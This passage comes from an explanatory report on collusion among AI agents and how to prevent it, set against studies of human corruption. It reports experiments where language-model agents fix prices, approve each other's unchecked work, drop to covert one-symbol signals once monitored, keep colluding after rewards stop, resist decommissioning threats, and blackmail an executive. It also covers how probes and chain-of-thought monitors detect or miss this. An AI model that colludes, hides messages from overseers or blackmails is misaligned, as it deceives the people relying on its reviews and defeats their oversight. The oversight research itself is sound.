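Small firms in Dushanbe, Tajikistan, used to hand in their tax returns in person every month, and each official dealt with the same firms repeatedly. *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption* (Okunogbe and Pouliquen, 2022) studied what happened when firms filed online instead. The researchers chose some of 1,498 firms at random and helped them through the whole registration process. Of the firms they helped, 93% later filed online, compared with 60% of the others.

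Filing online saved a firm about five hours a month, but it had no clear average effect on taxes or bribes. The average combined two opposite changes. The tax authority gives each firm a confidential score for how likely it is to evade tax. Among firms with above-median scores, filing online roughly doubled the tax they paid. Firms with lower scores seem to have paid less tax, perhaps 40% less, though this estimate is very imprecise. They also seem to have paid fewer bribes.

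Okunogbe and Pouliquen think the high-risk companies had been colluding with officials to reduce their tax, since a paper return is easier to change after a private conversation than an online one. Low-risk companies may have paid less after the reform because officials had been forcing them to overpay to meet collection targets, and online filing ended this form of extortion. But the reform may also have removed a useful check, because officials knew which companies were really doing business and could refuse a return that was obviously too low. The researchers suspect that both happened.

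The extra tax from high-risk companies did not last. Filing online was voluntary, and within six months 22% of the high-risk companies in the assisted group had gone back to paper, compared with 9% of the low-risk ones. In the second half of the year, the effect on high-risk companies' tax payments fell by more than half, and what remained could have been due to chance. Tajikistan has since barred firms that file online from returning to paper. If the software company let its agents choose between a restricted channel and an open one, the agents with something to hide would have the most reason to choose the open one.

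We should treat the contrast between the two groups with some caution, because Okunogbe and Pouliquen did not commit to splitting the companies by risk score before seeing the results.

### Hiding who made the bid

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) auctions licences to use radio frequencies, and an auction can last more than a hundred rounds. In the early auctions, bidders could see who had made every bid and could type in any amount. Some used the last three digits of a bid to name a licence. For example, a bidder could end a bid in 451 to warn a rival to stay away from licence 451.

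Bidders could also punish one another. In a 2006 auction, Cavalier Wireless bid on Hawaii, where T-Mobile had long been the highest bidder. T-Mobile immediately bid on Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier was leading and T-Mobile had never bid. Cavalier bid again to keep Columbia and did not bid on Hawaii again during the auction.

The FCC made both tactics harder by replacing free typing with a short menu of amounts and, in 2008, hiding bidders' identities until the auction was over. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) compares four auctions held under different rules. The share of bids at the lowest amount allowed was 51% when bidders could type any amount and about 99% in the three auctions with a menu. By one of the paper's definitions, episodes of retaliation fell from 136 in the 2006 auction to 78 in the 2008 auction, although the later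 auction attracted more than twice as many bids.

This was not a randomized experiment. The auctions sold different licences to different companies, and the earliest had many small bidders and no minimum price. Bajari and Yeo also point out that bidders may have found less obvious ways to collude. But the pattern makes sense, because firms cannot punish a rival for breaking an agreement if they don't know which rival broke it. It also fits the evidence from the Danish concrete market, where prices rose once each firm could see what its competitors charged.

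The software company could also hide the author's name from the reviewer and the reviewer's name from the author, because two agents that trade approvals need to know whose approval to return.

### Changing partners

Rotation applies the same principle by breaking up the long relationships that Tirole thought made favours easier to exchange. In 1998 the German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts, but there was little evidence that it worked.

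Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested the idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, mostly with students. One player acted as a firm and another as an official, although the instructions never mentioned bribery. The firm could send the official up to nine talers, an invented currency, and the official received three times the amount sent. The official then chose between an honest decision and one that favoured the firm but cost each player in the other pairs three talers. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

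If the firm sent nothing and the official decided honestly, each earned 36 talers. If the firm sent six talers and the official returned the favour, each earned 48. But an official who took the six talers and then decided honestly earned 54 and left the firm with 28. A selfish official who never expects to meet the firm again should take the money and decide honestly, so a firm that knows this should send nothing. If the two keep meeting, the official gains six talers by cheating the firm once but loses 12 in every later round if the firm stops paying.

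Abbink formed new pairs at random in each of 30 rounds and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which pairs stayed together. The average bribe offered was 1.65 talers with this rotation, compared with 2.93 in fixed pairs, and corrupt decisions were about two-thirds less common. Later experiments also found that rotation mainly affects the official. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials who had received a bribe were less likely to return the favour to a stranger. In *Committed to reciprocate on a bribe or blow the whistle* (2020), firms offered bribes just as often under rotation, but officials accepted fewer.

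It is unclear how well these results apply to real offices, where a firm can ask around about a new official. The closest randomized field study of transfers, *Making Moves Matter*, covered 525 property tax inspectors in Pakistan. Letting inspectors choose their next post in order of performance raised the annual growth of tax revenue by 30–41%. But the transfers were a prize for good work, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether separating inspectors from taxpayers reduces collusion. The gains also disappeared for inspectors who went through the scheme two years in a row, according to *Tournaments for postings*, a summary by the IGC, a research centre on economic growth. Rotation is also costly to run and sometimes backfires, according to *The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption*, a review of rotation in customs services by U4, an anti-corruption research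 centre.

### Closing the sellers' chat

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI agents cannot talk. Five AI sellers and five AI buyers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. In some sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round.

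Sellers that could chat asked for higher prices, and their asking prices moved closer together. The effect on sale prices is less certain. They averaged $90.52 with chat and $87.71 without it, but there were only ten sessions of each kind and the margins of error overlap. Sellers with chat also earned no more in total, perhaps because their high asking prices led to fewer sales.

In another version, sellers were told in their instructions that their messages were being monitored and that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded. An AI overseer read the messages. If it saw clear signs of collusion, all the sellers were limited to five characters per message for the rest of the session. The average price fell to $86.24.

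The warning alone does not seem to have stopped the sellers from colluding, because they began by openly discussing prices. After the overseer stepped in, they kept trying to coordinate with single symbols such as an arrow, but their prices drifted apart. The average price was close to the one in sessions without any chat, which suggests that the message limit accounted for much of the effect. But the sellers always received the warning, the overseer and the message limit together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

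The overseer made almost no difference when sellers were under pressure to make money. Agrawal and colleagues added a message from the chief executive threatening to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy profit margins. Lots then sold for about $96, with or without the overseer. The sellers may simply have refused to lower their prices, which does not require collusion. But a company that restricts its agents' messages undermines the restriction if it also threatens to shut them down over low margins. These models, like those in the blackmail experiment, date from 2025.

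### Changing one thing after collusion has formed

Companies often discover collusion only after it has become routine. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested what would stop it at that point. The experiment used the setting from Shi and colleagues, in which an agent may approve its partner's work only after reading the complete log, and correct verdicts earn points. Each agent could send two 200-character messages per round, which was far too little to share a log. Agents could therefore obey the rule only by rejecting everything, so the limit on communication had helped cause the collusion.

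Cahyono let each pair work until there had been two rounds in which both agents approved each other's work without the log. Cahyono then saved the pair's entire history and resumed it several times, changing one thing each time, so every version began with the same two agents and the same past. The experiment used 15 saved histories for each of three models. The table gives the share of the following rounds in which both agents again approved without the log.

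| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
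| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward continues | 12% | 79% | 16% |

Most pairs kept colluding after the reward stopped, even though they no longer gained from it. Pairs that had never received a reward did not collude at all, so the agents needed the reward to start colluding but not to continue. One DeepSeek agent noted that the reward had ended and that it should follow the protocol, then approved the work anyway. Pairs that had openly agreed to relax the rule were as persistent as pairs that had drifted into doing so.

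Cahyono also took histories from before the collusion began, in which the agents had mostly rejected each other's work, and changed the rule to allow approval based on a summary. Nearly all of these agents immediately began approving, so they were not just repeating their earlier behavior.

The penalty is more puzzling, because it applied every time an agent approved work without the log. Suppose the partner's work is right 87% of the time, as Luo and colleagues found for one model in this setting. Approving it without the log earns 8.7 points on average but incurs the 10-point penalty, for a net loss of 1.3 points. Rejecting it earns 1.3 points on average. An agent that considered only its own verdict should therefore have stopped approving work without the log.

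But each agent also earns 10 points when its partner judges its work correctly. Each can expect 8.7 + 8.7 − 10 = 7.4 points if both approve, and 2.6 if both reject. The penalty was large enough to deter either agent alone, but the pair still gained by colluding. The roads department has the same problem when the contractor can afford to raise the bribe. This may be part of the explanation. The agents also had only four rounds to notice an unexplained drop in their points, and agents that keep colluding after the reward ends are probably not paying close attention to points.

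An audit message that named the violation had a large effect on GPT-6-Luna and a much smaller one on the other two models. The results also depended on the task. In a small follow-up where GPT-6-Luna answered questions from a database instead of checking code, it almost stopped colluding when it received the audit message or learned that the reward had ended.

### A new partner or a blank memory

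Cahyono replaced an agent by wiping its memory, so a fresh copy of the same model took over under the old name. With the reward off, the fresh copy never approved work without the log, and the pair stopped colluding. But the agent that kept its memory still approved work without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. Telling GPT-6-Luna's agents that they had a new partner made no difference.

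When the reward continued, the newcomer soon joined in. Within five rounds, collusion had returned in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one experienced agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two fresh ones. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek's agents picked it up so quickly that an experienced partner could not speed them up. A newcomer from a different model did not prevent collusion either, since it returned in 69 of 90 such runs.

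Bribery among the students in Bonn depended on the prospect of meeting the same partner again, whereas these AI agents treated a summary as good enough evidence no matter who came next. Rotation can break up an exchange of favours but not correct a bad habit that an agent takes with it. The software company would need to know which of these problems it had before shuffling its reviewers.

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every history when the reward had stopped. If the reward continued, the agents could learn to collude again, and DeepSeek's agents colluded in 79% of rounds.

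Deleting only part of the agents' memory did not reliably stop collusion. Cahyono deleted the past messages, the agents' private notes, or the reasons they had given for their verdicts. Without the past messages, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding, but Gemini still colluded in 45% of rounds and DeepSeek in 100%. Deleting the private notes had little effect on collusion in any model.

How long GPT-6-Luna agents kept colluding after the reward ended depended on their memory of the rewarded rounds. In a pilot with five histories, agents that could remember only their last two rounds stopped immediately. Agents that remembered five rounds continued for a while and stopped as the rewarded rounds dropped out of memory.

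### Why repairing the rule worked

Cahyono also removed the cause of the problem by notifying the agents that the character limit no longer applied and that they could send complete logs. For the next three rounds, one agent's work contained a deliberate fault. Agents that had been colluding approved only 2 of 135 faulty pieces of work, and agents with wiped memories approved none.

The penalty left the impossible rule in place. Even an agent that obeyed the rule would have been useless as a reviewer, because it would have rejected everything.

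The repair removed the agents' incentive to break the rule. Under the message limit, breaking it was worth 7.4 points on average. Once an agent can read the log and reach the right verdict, following the rule earns close to 10 points, and skipping the log loses about 1.3 points. The gain g in the deterrence condition is now negative, so the principal doesn't have to catch anyone to deter violations.

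But that advantage is small, and it disappears if reading a long log takes time or computation worth more than 1.3 points to the agent. This may be why Luo and colleagues found that their untrained model often approved work without the log even when its partner could send it. Cahyono's test was also easier to pass in one respect, since it counted only approvals of faulty work. It did not show whether the agents would insist on seeing a log that their partner had failed to send.

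A principal can also fix the rule instead of the channel. In another pilot with GPT-6-Luna, a new rule allowed an agent to approve work if its partner quoted the last line of its test results, which fits easily into a short message. Partners sent the line in 55 of 60 cases, and agents that had been colluding under the old rule never approved the work in the other five. When an auditor asked such agents whether the complete log had arrived, they always truthfully said no, although their partner lost points as a result. They seem to have stopped following one unworkable rule without becoming dishonest in general.

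Before punishing its reviewers, then, the software company should check whether an honest reviewer could do what it asks. OpenAI's agents also started cooperating in secret when they faced tasks they could not solve by permitted means. But changing the rule will not help if it was already workable. The contractor could have laid asphalt of the proper thickness but chose not to because thin asphalt was cheaper, so the department still needs audits and penalties.

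### Why closing a channel may not stop the messages

Agents that work together have to share something, even if only a folder of files, a list of prices or a queue of finished tasks. If one agent can change it and another can see the change, they can use it to pass messages. The principal may not think of such a side channel as a way to communicate. OpenAI's agents improvised their message board on a server they all needed for their work.

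Narrowing a channel reduces how much information it can carry. Three freely chosen digits give 1,000 possibilities, or about 10 bits, while a menu of nine amounts gives about 3 bits. The FCC's menu therefore left bidders some room to signal, but they rarely chose anything except the lowest amount. Signalling with a higher bid is risky because the bidder may have to pay it. An AI agent that signals through the wording of a file or the order of its tasks usually loses nothing by doing so, so narrowing a channel may deter it less.

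Some collusion requires little or no messaging. In the simulated market with fines, AI firms that could not talk still divided up the products, because each could see what the other produced.

Outside records can make up for a wiped memory too. Cahyono ran a small pilot of the metal auction in which the sellers lost their memory and their chat after 20 rounds. They looked up past trades in the public record and kept asking the same price. This is not clear evidence of collusion, because prices in most of these sessions were near or below the competitive level and no seller could gain by undercutting the others. But it shows that wiping an agent's memory has little effect if the agent can look up its past trades elsewhere.

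Closing the official channel can also make collusion harder to detect. A single arrow is harder to recognise as collusion than a sentence that proposes a price, because the arrow could mean several things. If the software company bans chat and its reviewers move to a side channel, it loses the messages it used to read and may take the silence to mean that the collusion has stopped. The company could check by rerunning the tests on a sample of approved changes.

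### What separation costs

Limits on contact also block useful information. Tajik officials may have used their knowledge of local firms to catch tax returns that reported too little, and online filing removed that opportunity. Abbink notes that rotated officials need time to learn each new job and broader training to cover several. A ban on chat would stop the kind of early warning that kept most of Vaid's agents from copying a cheat.

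AI agents need no time to settle in after a transfer, but an agent whose memory has been wiped has to read everything again. It has lost its record of which part of the program breaks easily and which fix failed last week. Cahyono did not measure this loss, which could easily exceed the benefit. Suppose wiping the reviewers' memory after every task prevents four faulty approvals a month that would each cost $3,000 to fix. If relearning the code costs an extra $15,000 a month, the company is $3,000 a month worse off.

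How much these limits hinder the work depends on what the agents need from each other. A team designing a new feature has to discuss it freely, but an author and a reviewer can work with much less communication. The author has to supply the code and evidence that it works, and the reviewer has to be able to ask questions and explain a rejection. The company could have its own software attach the complete test log to every change, so that the evidence doesn't depend on the author sending it. It could pass questions and answers through a monitored channel that hides the agents' identities from each other. It could also keep a project file of useful facts about the code that leaves out reviewers' past verdicts and the reasons for them. Cahyono's results with partial memory suggest testing this restriction on memory separately for each model.

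## Can agents be brought to report one another?

Colluding partners know more about their arrangement than any auditor is likely to find out. A contractor who laid thin asphalt and the inspector who certified it, for example, could each easily prove the fraud. Competition authorities try to obtain this knowledge through leniency programmes, which typically waive the penalty for the first cartel member to confess and may reduce it for members that cooperate later. When the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016, MAN paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. Idowu and colleagues put MAN's saving at about €1.2 billion.

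### The race to confess

Suppose two contractors secretly agree not to undercut each other, and each makes an extra $20,000 on its next road contract. If neither reports the agreement, the department's audits have a 10% chance of uncovering it. A contractor that is caught loses $100,000, including the extra $20,000. If both keep quiet, each can expect to gain $20,000 − 0.10 × $100,000 = $10,000, so audits alone do not deter them.

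The department now offers leniency. The first contractor to confess hands back its $20,000 and pays nothing more, while the other pays the full penalty even if it confesses later. If both decide to confess, each has an even chance of confessing first. The table shows what each can expect.

| | B stays silent | B confesses |
|---|---|---|
| A stays silent | A: +$10,000, B: +$10,000 | A: −$80,000, B: $0 |
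| A confesses | A: $0, B: −$80,000 | A: −$40,000, B: −$40,000 |

If A is certain that B will stay silent, A does best to stay silent too. But A should confess if it thinks the chance that B will confess is above 20%. B can also work this out, so B has more reason to worry that A will confess. Without leniency, confessing would cost either agent $80,000, so neither would need to worry that the other would confess.

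The department can also reward the first contractor that confesses. Any reward above $10,000 makes confessing the better choice whatever the other contractor does. But a reward of $100,000 would encourage the two contractors to stage a violation. They could fix a price, have one of them report it, and split the reward. Together they would collect $100,000 and lose only $80,000. Idowu and colleagues warn that AI agents might take turns doing this. The reward therefore has to stay below what the blamed contractor would lose.

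For AI agents, that limit may be close to zero. Idowu and colleagues point out that developers can easily reset or copy an agent, which erases its record. If the agent that takes the blame loses nothing, the pair gains from any reward, however small.

Long partnerships are also hard to break. If the contractors expect to share eight more contracts, silence is worth up to $80,000 to each of them, and no reward can exceed that without making staged violations profitable. A contractor that confesses may face a price war as well. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal for pricing programs in which the principal insures the first seller to cut its price, making up its lost revenue only if the others retaliate. In theory the principal never has to pay, because all the sellers rush to cut prices first, which ends the collusion and leaves them no reason to retaliate.

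Leniency seems to work on real cartels, although nobody has tested it in a randomised trial. Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) studied 20 years of American cartel cases. These records include only the cartels that prosecutors found, so Miller used a model of cartel behaviour to draw conclusions about the rest. The results were consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence, but other changes in enforcement over those years could have contributed. Brenner found no evidence that the European Commission's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder.

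Firms can also confess to one cartel to protect others. *Antitrust Leniency with Multiproduct Colluders* (Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall, 2015) shows in a theoretical model that firms may form a "sacrificial cartel" in a minor product and confess to it, which makes convictions in their more valuable products less likely. An AI reviewer could similarly report its partner for a trivial formatting error while both kept skipping the tests.

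### Protecting the informant

Bystanders often know about collusion too, but may fear revenge. Suppose a truck driver knows that the contractor's loads are short. If the department inspects a site only after a complaint, the contractor will know from any inspection that somebody has talked. The contractor can therefore threaten to fire the driver if an inspector arrives. If the threat works, the driver stays silent and the contractor never has to carry it out.

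Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, conclude that when whistle-blowers face threats, an overseer must not respond fully to their reports. Interventions must be tied to complaints loosely enough that an intervention does not prove anyone complained. They suggest first getting people to complain, then increasing enforcement without making each intervention stronger evidence of a complaint.

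Random audits can protect informants from exposure. Suppose the roads department receives complaints about ten of its 200 projects. If it audits only those ten, every audit exposes an informant. If it also audits 30 projects chosen by lottery, only one audit in four follows a complaint, and the extra audits may also deter contractors nobody has complained about.

In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related form of protection in a randomized experiment at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. For some workers, the system recorded every answer as given. For others, it recorded every "yes" and a fifth of the "no" answers as complaints. The interviewers explained this beforehand, so these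 workers knew a recorded complaint would not prove they had made one.

Without added protection, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% sexual harassment and 9.9% threats. Randomly recording some answers as complaints raised these figures by 4.4, 4.8 and 4.5 percentage points. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the name of the worker's team had a clear effect.

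With the protection, an estimated 5.7% of workers reported physical harassment, or 57 in every 1,000. The system would also turn about 189 of the other 943 answers into complaints, for a total of 246. A supervisor who obtained the list could be only 23% sure that a worker on it had really complained. The company can still estimate the true rate, because it knows how many answers the system changed:

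(0.2456 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.057.

The reporting system has to add random false reports itself. Older survey methods leave this step to respondents, who are asked to roll a die in private and say "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. Boudreau and colleagues note that many people ignore the die and give the safe answer, which removes the protection for everyone else. AI agents could likewise ignore a principal's instruction to add random false reports.

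The experiment shows that protected people complain more, but not that this reduces misconduct. Managers received only the totals, and no supervisor faced punishment. Harassment differs from collusion because the victim wants it to stop, while a colluding partner profits from silence. This kind of protection is therefore more likely to help the truck driver than to persuade the inspector to report.

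### Why AI teams keep problems to themselves

An AI agent may stay silent about other agents' misconduct even if it isn't afraid of anyone. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human. In a large group, each agent may treat the problem as someone else's job.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied this diffusion of responsibility. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it was impossible to meet both targets. Sometimes one agent did all the work, and sometimes a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents.

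The teams' programs caught fewer sepsis cases than the single agents' programs. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share caught was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most 5 points for two other models. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap. However, the AI model that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its labels.

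In one version, coding agents had to report any safety concern to the manager, but the gap remained. A likely reason is that an agent testing only its own part of the program has little to report. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either.

Teams did better when one coding agent was the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, teams reliably did about as well as single agents. On a second task, building a news recommender, this combination was again the most reliable, although for one model it only partly closed the gap between teams and single agents.

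None of these agents was trying to hide anything, so the results are most relevant to collusion that develops through neglect. The software company could make one agent responsible for checking that reviewers run the tests. But if agents collude deliberately, they would only have to win over this safety lead, so the company would still need to audit it.

Training agents as a team may make them less willing to report to anyone outside it. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained groups of up to nine agents on a shared reward. In safety tests, the agents almost always refused to take harmful actions throughout training, but they became less likely to report to humans in two of three scenarios, one about other agents taking control and one about a cyberattack. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, but they did not test that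 explanation. A shared reward also undermines leniency, because an agent that reports its partner loses whatever the team loses.

Giving agents someone outside the team to turn to may help. Gomez (2025), in *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment*, tested this with ten models and 66,600 samples, using the same blackmail scenario as the experiment on stated audit probabilities. When the model could raise concerns through an external channel that guaranteed a pause and an independent review, the average blackmail rate fell from about 39% to about 1%. The channel gave a model facing shutdown another way to contest the decision, but a colluding agent that has no objection to its arrangement lacks that reason to use it.

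### Training agents to report themselves

Developers can also train agents to report their own misbehavior. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained models on examples in which an agent with a hidden harmful task used a reporting tool each time it worked on that task. They then tested the models in 15 new settings. GPT-4.1's rate of harmful actions that succeeded undetected fell from 56% to 6%, and self-reports caught more than a separate monitor of similar ability did.

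The trained habit of self-reporting also appeared when nobody had told the model to misbehave. In one test, a model blackmailed an executive and then reported itself. But the habit weakened when instructions presented the harmful task as routine, and self-reports combined with a separate monitor held up best. The models are now old, and the experiment did not test whether an agent would report a partner.

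OpenAI has tried rewarding confessions during training. Its researchers, quoted in Willison (2026), compare the method to an "anonymous tip line" where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward it earned by cheating. This is more generous than leniency for cartels, whose members usually have to give up their gains. It need not encourage models to stage violations if an honest report of good behaviour earns as much as an honest confession.

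OpenAI found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had broken a rule out of confusion than when they had broken it intentionally. This seriously limits the use of confessions to detect hidden collusion, which may develop without any of the agents recognising it as a violation. For example, an agent that has gradually come to treat a summary as equivalent to a complete log may not confess to submitting only the summary.

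### Can leniency move an agent that ignores its score?

Leniency waives or reduces a penalty, so it can only influence an agent that wants to avoid the penalty. The unexplained fine in Cahyono's experiment did not reliably stop pairs that were already colluding, so a promise to waive it would probably not have led them to confess. The simulated firms that reduced their collusion after repeated fines are better candidates for leniency, because they were instructed to maximise profit. But nobody has tested whether one of these firms would confess to avoid a fine.

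Questioning agents may work better than rewarding them for reporting, since Cahyono's agents answered an auditor truthfully even when the truth hurt their partner. The software company could question each reviewer separately about specifics, such as which tests it ran and what the last line of the output said. To answer, the reviewer would not need to value its own score or think of its conduct as collusion. But this approach depends on the agents' honesty, and Cahyono tested it only in a small pilot with one model and agents that had no plan to deceive.

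### The cost of false reports

AI agents can make accusations with very little effort. Suppose the software company's agents make 1,000 code changes a month, and reviewers skip the tests on 20 of them. If other agents report 80% of these violations and wrongly report 5% of the remaining changes, the company receives 16 true reports and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of the reports are correct.

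Checking every accusation may still be worthwhile if checks are cheap. At $100 per check, the company spends $6,500 to find 16 violations, or about $406 each. If a faulty change costs $3,000 to repair, checking pays as long as at least three of the 16 violations involve a faulty change. But an automatic penalty for every accused reviewer would punish 49 that had done nothing wrong, and agents could use it to get rid of a strict reviewer.

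Many accusations are harder to check than a skipped test. Idowu and colleagues note that a human whistleblower can hand over emails, while an AI agent may offer only a summary or an estimate of how likely collusion is. The company should therefore ask the agent where to find evidence, such as a message, a file or a missing test run.

Waiting for a second report would reduce false alarms but could miss most violations. In the garment factories, only about 8% of the teams with one report of sexual harassment had another. When two reviewers collude alone, there may be no other witness. The company can instead treat a single report as a reason to audit, and give any reward only after the audit confirms the report. It should not penalise honest mistakes, because that would give unsure agents a reason to say nothing.

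## What can overseers observe in AI agents that auditors cannot observe in people?

An auditor can check the roads inspector's certificates and drill into the street, but can't see what the inspector was thinking or rerun the site visit with a different contractor. Overseers of AI agents can come close to both. They can often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, measure the activity inside the model, and rerun the model from a saved point with one detail changed. They can also look for signs of collusion in the results, as auditors of people do.

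### Reading the agents' reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before they act. If two agents are fixing prices, a monitor might find the plan there. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared the reasoning of nine models with their behaviour. Two or three copies of a model each ran a firm and set prices for 300 rounds. They could see one another's previous prices but could not exchange messages. Lee and Park measured collusion as

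(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

If a firm would earn $100 by competing and $200 under perfect collusion, a profit of $156 scores 0.56.

They checked whether the factors that statistically predicted an agent's prices, such as a rival's last price, appeared in its reasoning. They also checked whether the reasoning sounded cooperative or competitive about as often as the prices were.

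With two firms, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.98, which is almost perfect collusion. The intent to cooperate was explicit in its reasoning, but its account of what drove its prices was poor. GPT-5 scored 0.56 and gave the most accurate account of any model. Across the nine models, how much a model colluded had no clear relationship to how accurately it described the causes of its prices. An overseer therefore can't assume an agent is competing honestly because it explains its prices accurately.

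The paper's subtitle overstates the evidence by saying that monitoring the chain of thought "cannot detect" collusion. Lee and Park did not run a monitor, and they accept that a regulator could have recognised the Claude models' coordination from their reasoning. Their measure of intent is also crude because it compares each price with the rival's previous one, so two firms that both keep charging a monopoly price count as neutral. They ran each model only six to ten times with two firms, and none of the models is newer than 2025.

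Some collusion may never appear in agents' reasoning. Rose and colleagues repeated an experiment by Shi and colleagues in which agents may approve work only after reading a complete log. At least one agent broke the rule in 229 of 480 rounds, but an AI judge found reasoning about collusion in only two of them. Some of these agents may have judged the work badly or no longer seen anything wrong with approving it.

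### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these activations as input. Researchers record activations from colluding and honest agents and calculate the weights that best separate the two groups. The probe then multiplies each of a new agent's activations by the corresponding weight and adds the results to get a score. For example, if a layer had only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, with weights of 0.6, 0 and 0.8, the score would be 1.2 + 0 + 0.4 = 1.6.

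Rose and colleagues built a set of tests called NARCBench to find out whether probes can detect collusion in unfamiliar settings. They trained the probes on committees of four agents that voted between two options. In half the runs, two agents had secret instructions to push the worse option and a private channel for planning. They then tested the probes on other tasks, including sabotaged code reviews, stock manipulation and a blackjack game in which one agent counted cards and passed the count to a partner through innocent-looking table talk.

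Because collusion involves several agents, the researchers also had to combine the agents' scores. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 3.0, 2.6, 0.4 and 0.2 give 2.8 − 0.3 = 2.5. The best method varied with the task and the model, which makes sense because the highest score is most useful when one agent stands out, while an average works better when several look slightly suspicious.

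The researchers mainly report AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random colluding run higher than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. In the blackjack game, the best method for each of four models reached 0.99 to 1.00. AI monitors that read the table talk did much worse. In Oxford Engineering's *How can we tell when AI agents are secretly colluding?* (2026), co-author Carissa Cullen says Claude Sonnet 5 marked every run as collusion when the team told it to look for suspicious behaviour.

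The probes did less well on the other unfamiliar tasks. With the alarm set to go off in only 1% of honest runs, the best method caught 38% of colluding runs. This figure is uncertain because there were only 36 honest runs, so a single false alarm would put the rate at almost 3%. In the repeat of Shi and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had told the agents to collude, three of the five methods did no better than chance and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73.

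### Does the probe detect a decision or an instruction?

Every colluder in NARCBench had instructions to collude, and no honest agent did, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction with a note saying they had decided not to follow it, and then refused. A probe trained using NARCBench's method could not tell these agents from real colluders (AUROC 0.46). The roads department would have the same problem if a test showed whether a contractor had offered the inspector a bribe but not whether the inspector had taken it.

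Mohsin and Rahman then trained two better probes. They trained the first to separate instructed colluders from a wide range of other agents, including those that refused. They trained the second only on agents that had received identical instructions and chosen whether to join, so it could not rely on the instruction. They also removed the instruction and the agents' private messages from the text the model processed, to see how much each probe depended on the instruction.

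| Test | Probe trained on instructed colluders | Probe trained on free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Colluders against refusers (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| The same, with the instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Attempts caught with 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The first probe's excellent results came mostly from the instruction. The second probe shows that the activations contain some information about the agent's decision, but it missed more than half the attempts to collude. Its worst false alarms came from agents that had coordinated honestly in private, and training it on more examples did not help. It is therefore poor at distinguishing cooperation from collusion, which is the distinction a principal most needs.

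Some earlier results looked good because the monitor scored the committee after the vote, when it could find successful collusion just by checking whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option. That check reached an AUROC of 0.99 after the vote but was useless before it. Comparisons with monitors that read public messages can also mislead. In 57% of attempts, no colluder publicly argued for the chosen option before the vote, so these monitors had almost nothing to find.

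The probes detected some uninstructed collusion. Mohsin and Rahman trained a model on colluding agents' replies until it colluded without being prompted to. Both probes usually scored these agents higher than honest ones, but neither worked well as an alarm at its original threshold. The first flagged every colluding run but also 21–28% of honest runs, while the second flagged no honest runs but only 14% of colluding ones.

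Probes therefore look most promising when an attacker has inserted a secret instruction into an agent's input. OpenAI's agents had no such instruction, and the software company's two reviewers have none either. On episodes released from Shi and colleagues' original experiment, Mohsin and Rahman's probe did no better than chance. A simple word-counting classifier reached 0.89 because the agents had openly agreed in their messages to break the rule. The judge that found only two cases in 229 had examined the agents' justifications and reflections. A monitor should probably read agents' messages to each other as well as their explanations of what they did.

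Other tools translate a model's internal activity into text that people can read. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but in December 2026 its interpretability team judged them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Replaying a message to an outsider

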